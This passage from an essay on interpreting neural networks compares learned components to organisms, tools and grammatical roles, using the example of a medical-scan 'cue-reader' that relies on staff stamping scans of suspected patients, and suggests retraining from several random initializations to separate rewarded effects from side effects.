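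Grammar also limits how many phrases can fill a role. A simple English clause has one subject, so a reader who has found it can stop looking. In a network, several components can fill the same role, as the two identical cue-readers showed. Finding one doesn't rule out others, and if that one stops filling the role after a shift, another may still fill it.

### Questions worth keeping

The comparison with organisms is still a good reason to ask which of a component's effects training rewarded and which are side effects. Retraining the network from several random initializations helps to tell them apart. An effect that training rewards should tend to recur across runs, though perhaps in a different part of the network, while one left over from the starting weights should vary. Recurrence doesn't prove that training rewarded an effect, because a side effect of a mechanism that forms in every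 run will also recur.

Someone who thinks of a learned component as a tool would ask what a buyer of machinery would ask, namely what range of inputs it has been tested on and what it needs from the parts around it. An accurate specification for the cue-reader would include the condition that its signal is useful only where staff stamp the scans of patients they suspect. A hospital could check this condition by asking its staff whether they do so.

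The comparison with grammar suggests naming the whole before naming a part's role. A word is a subject only within a sentence. Likewise, saying that a component "helps with diagnosis" means little until we specify whether the whole is the network alone or the network together with the staff who stamp the scans, and how we will score its answers.
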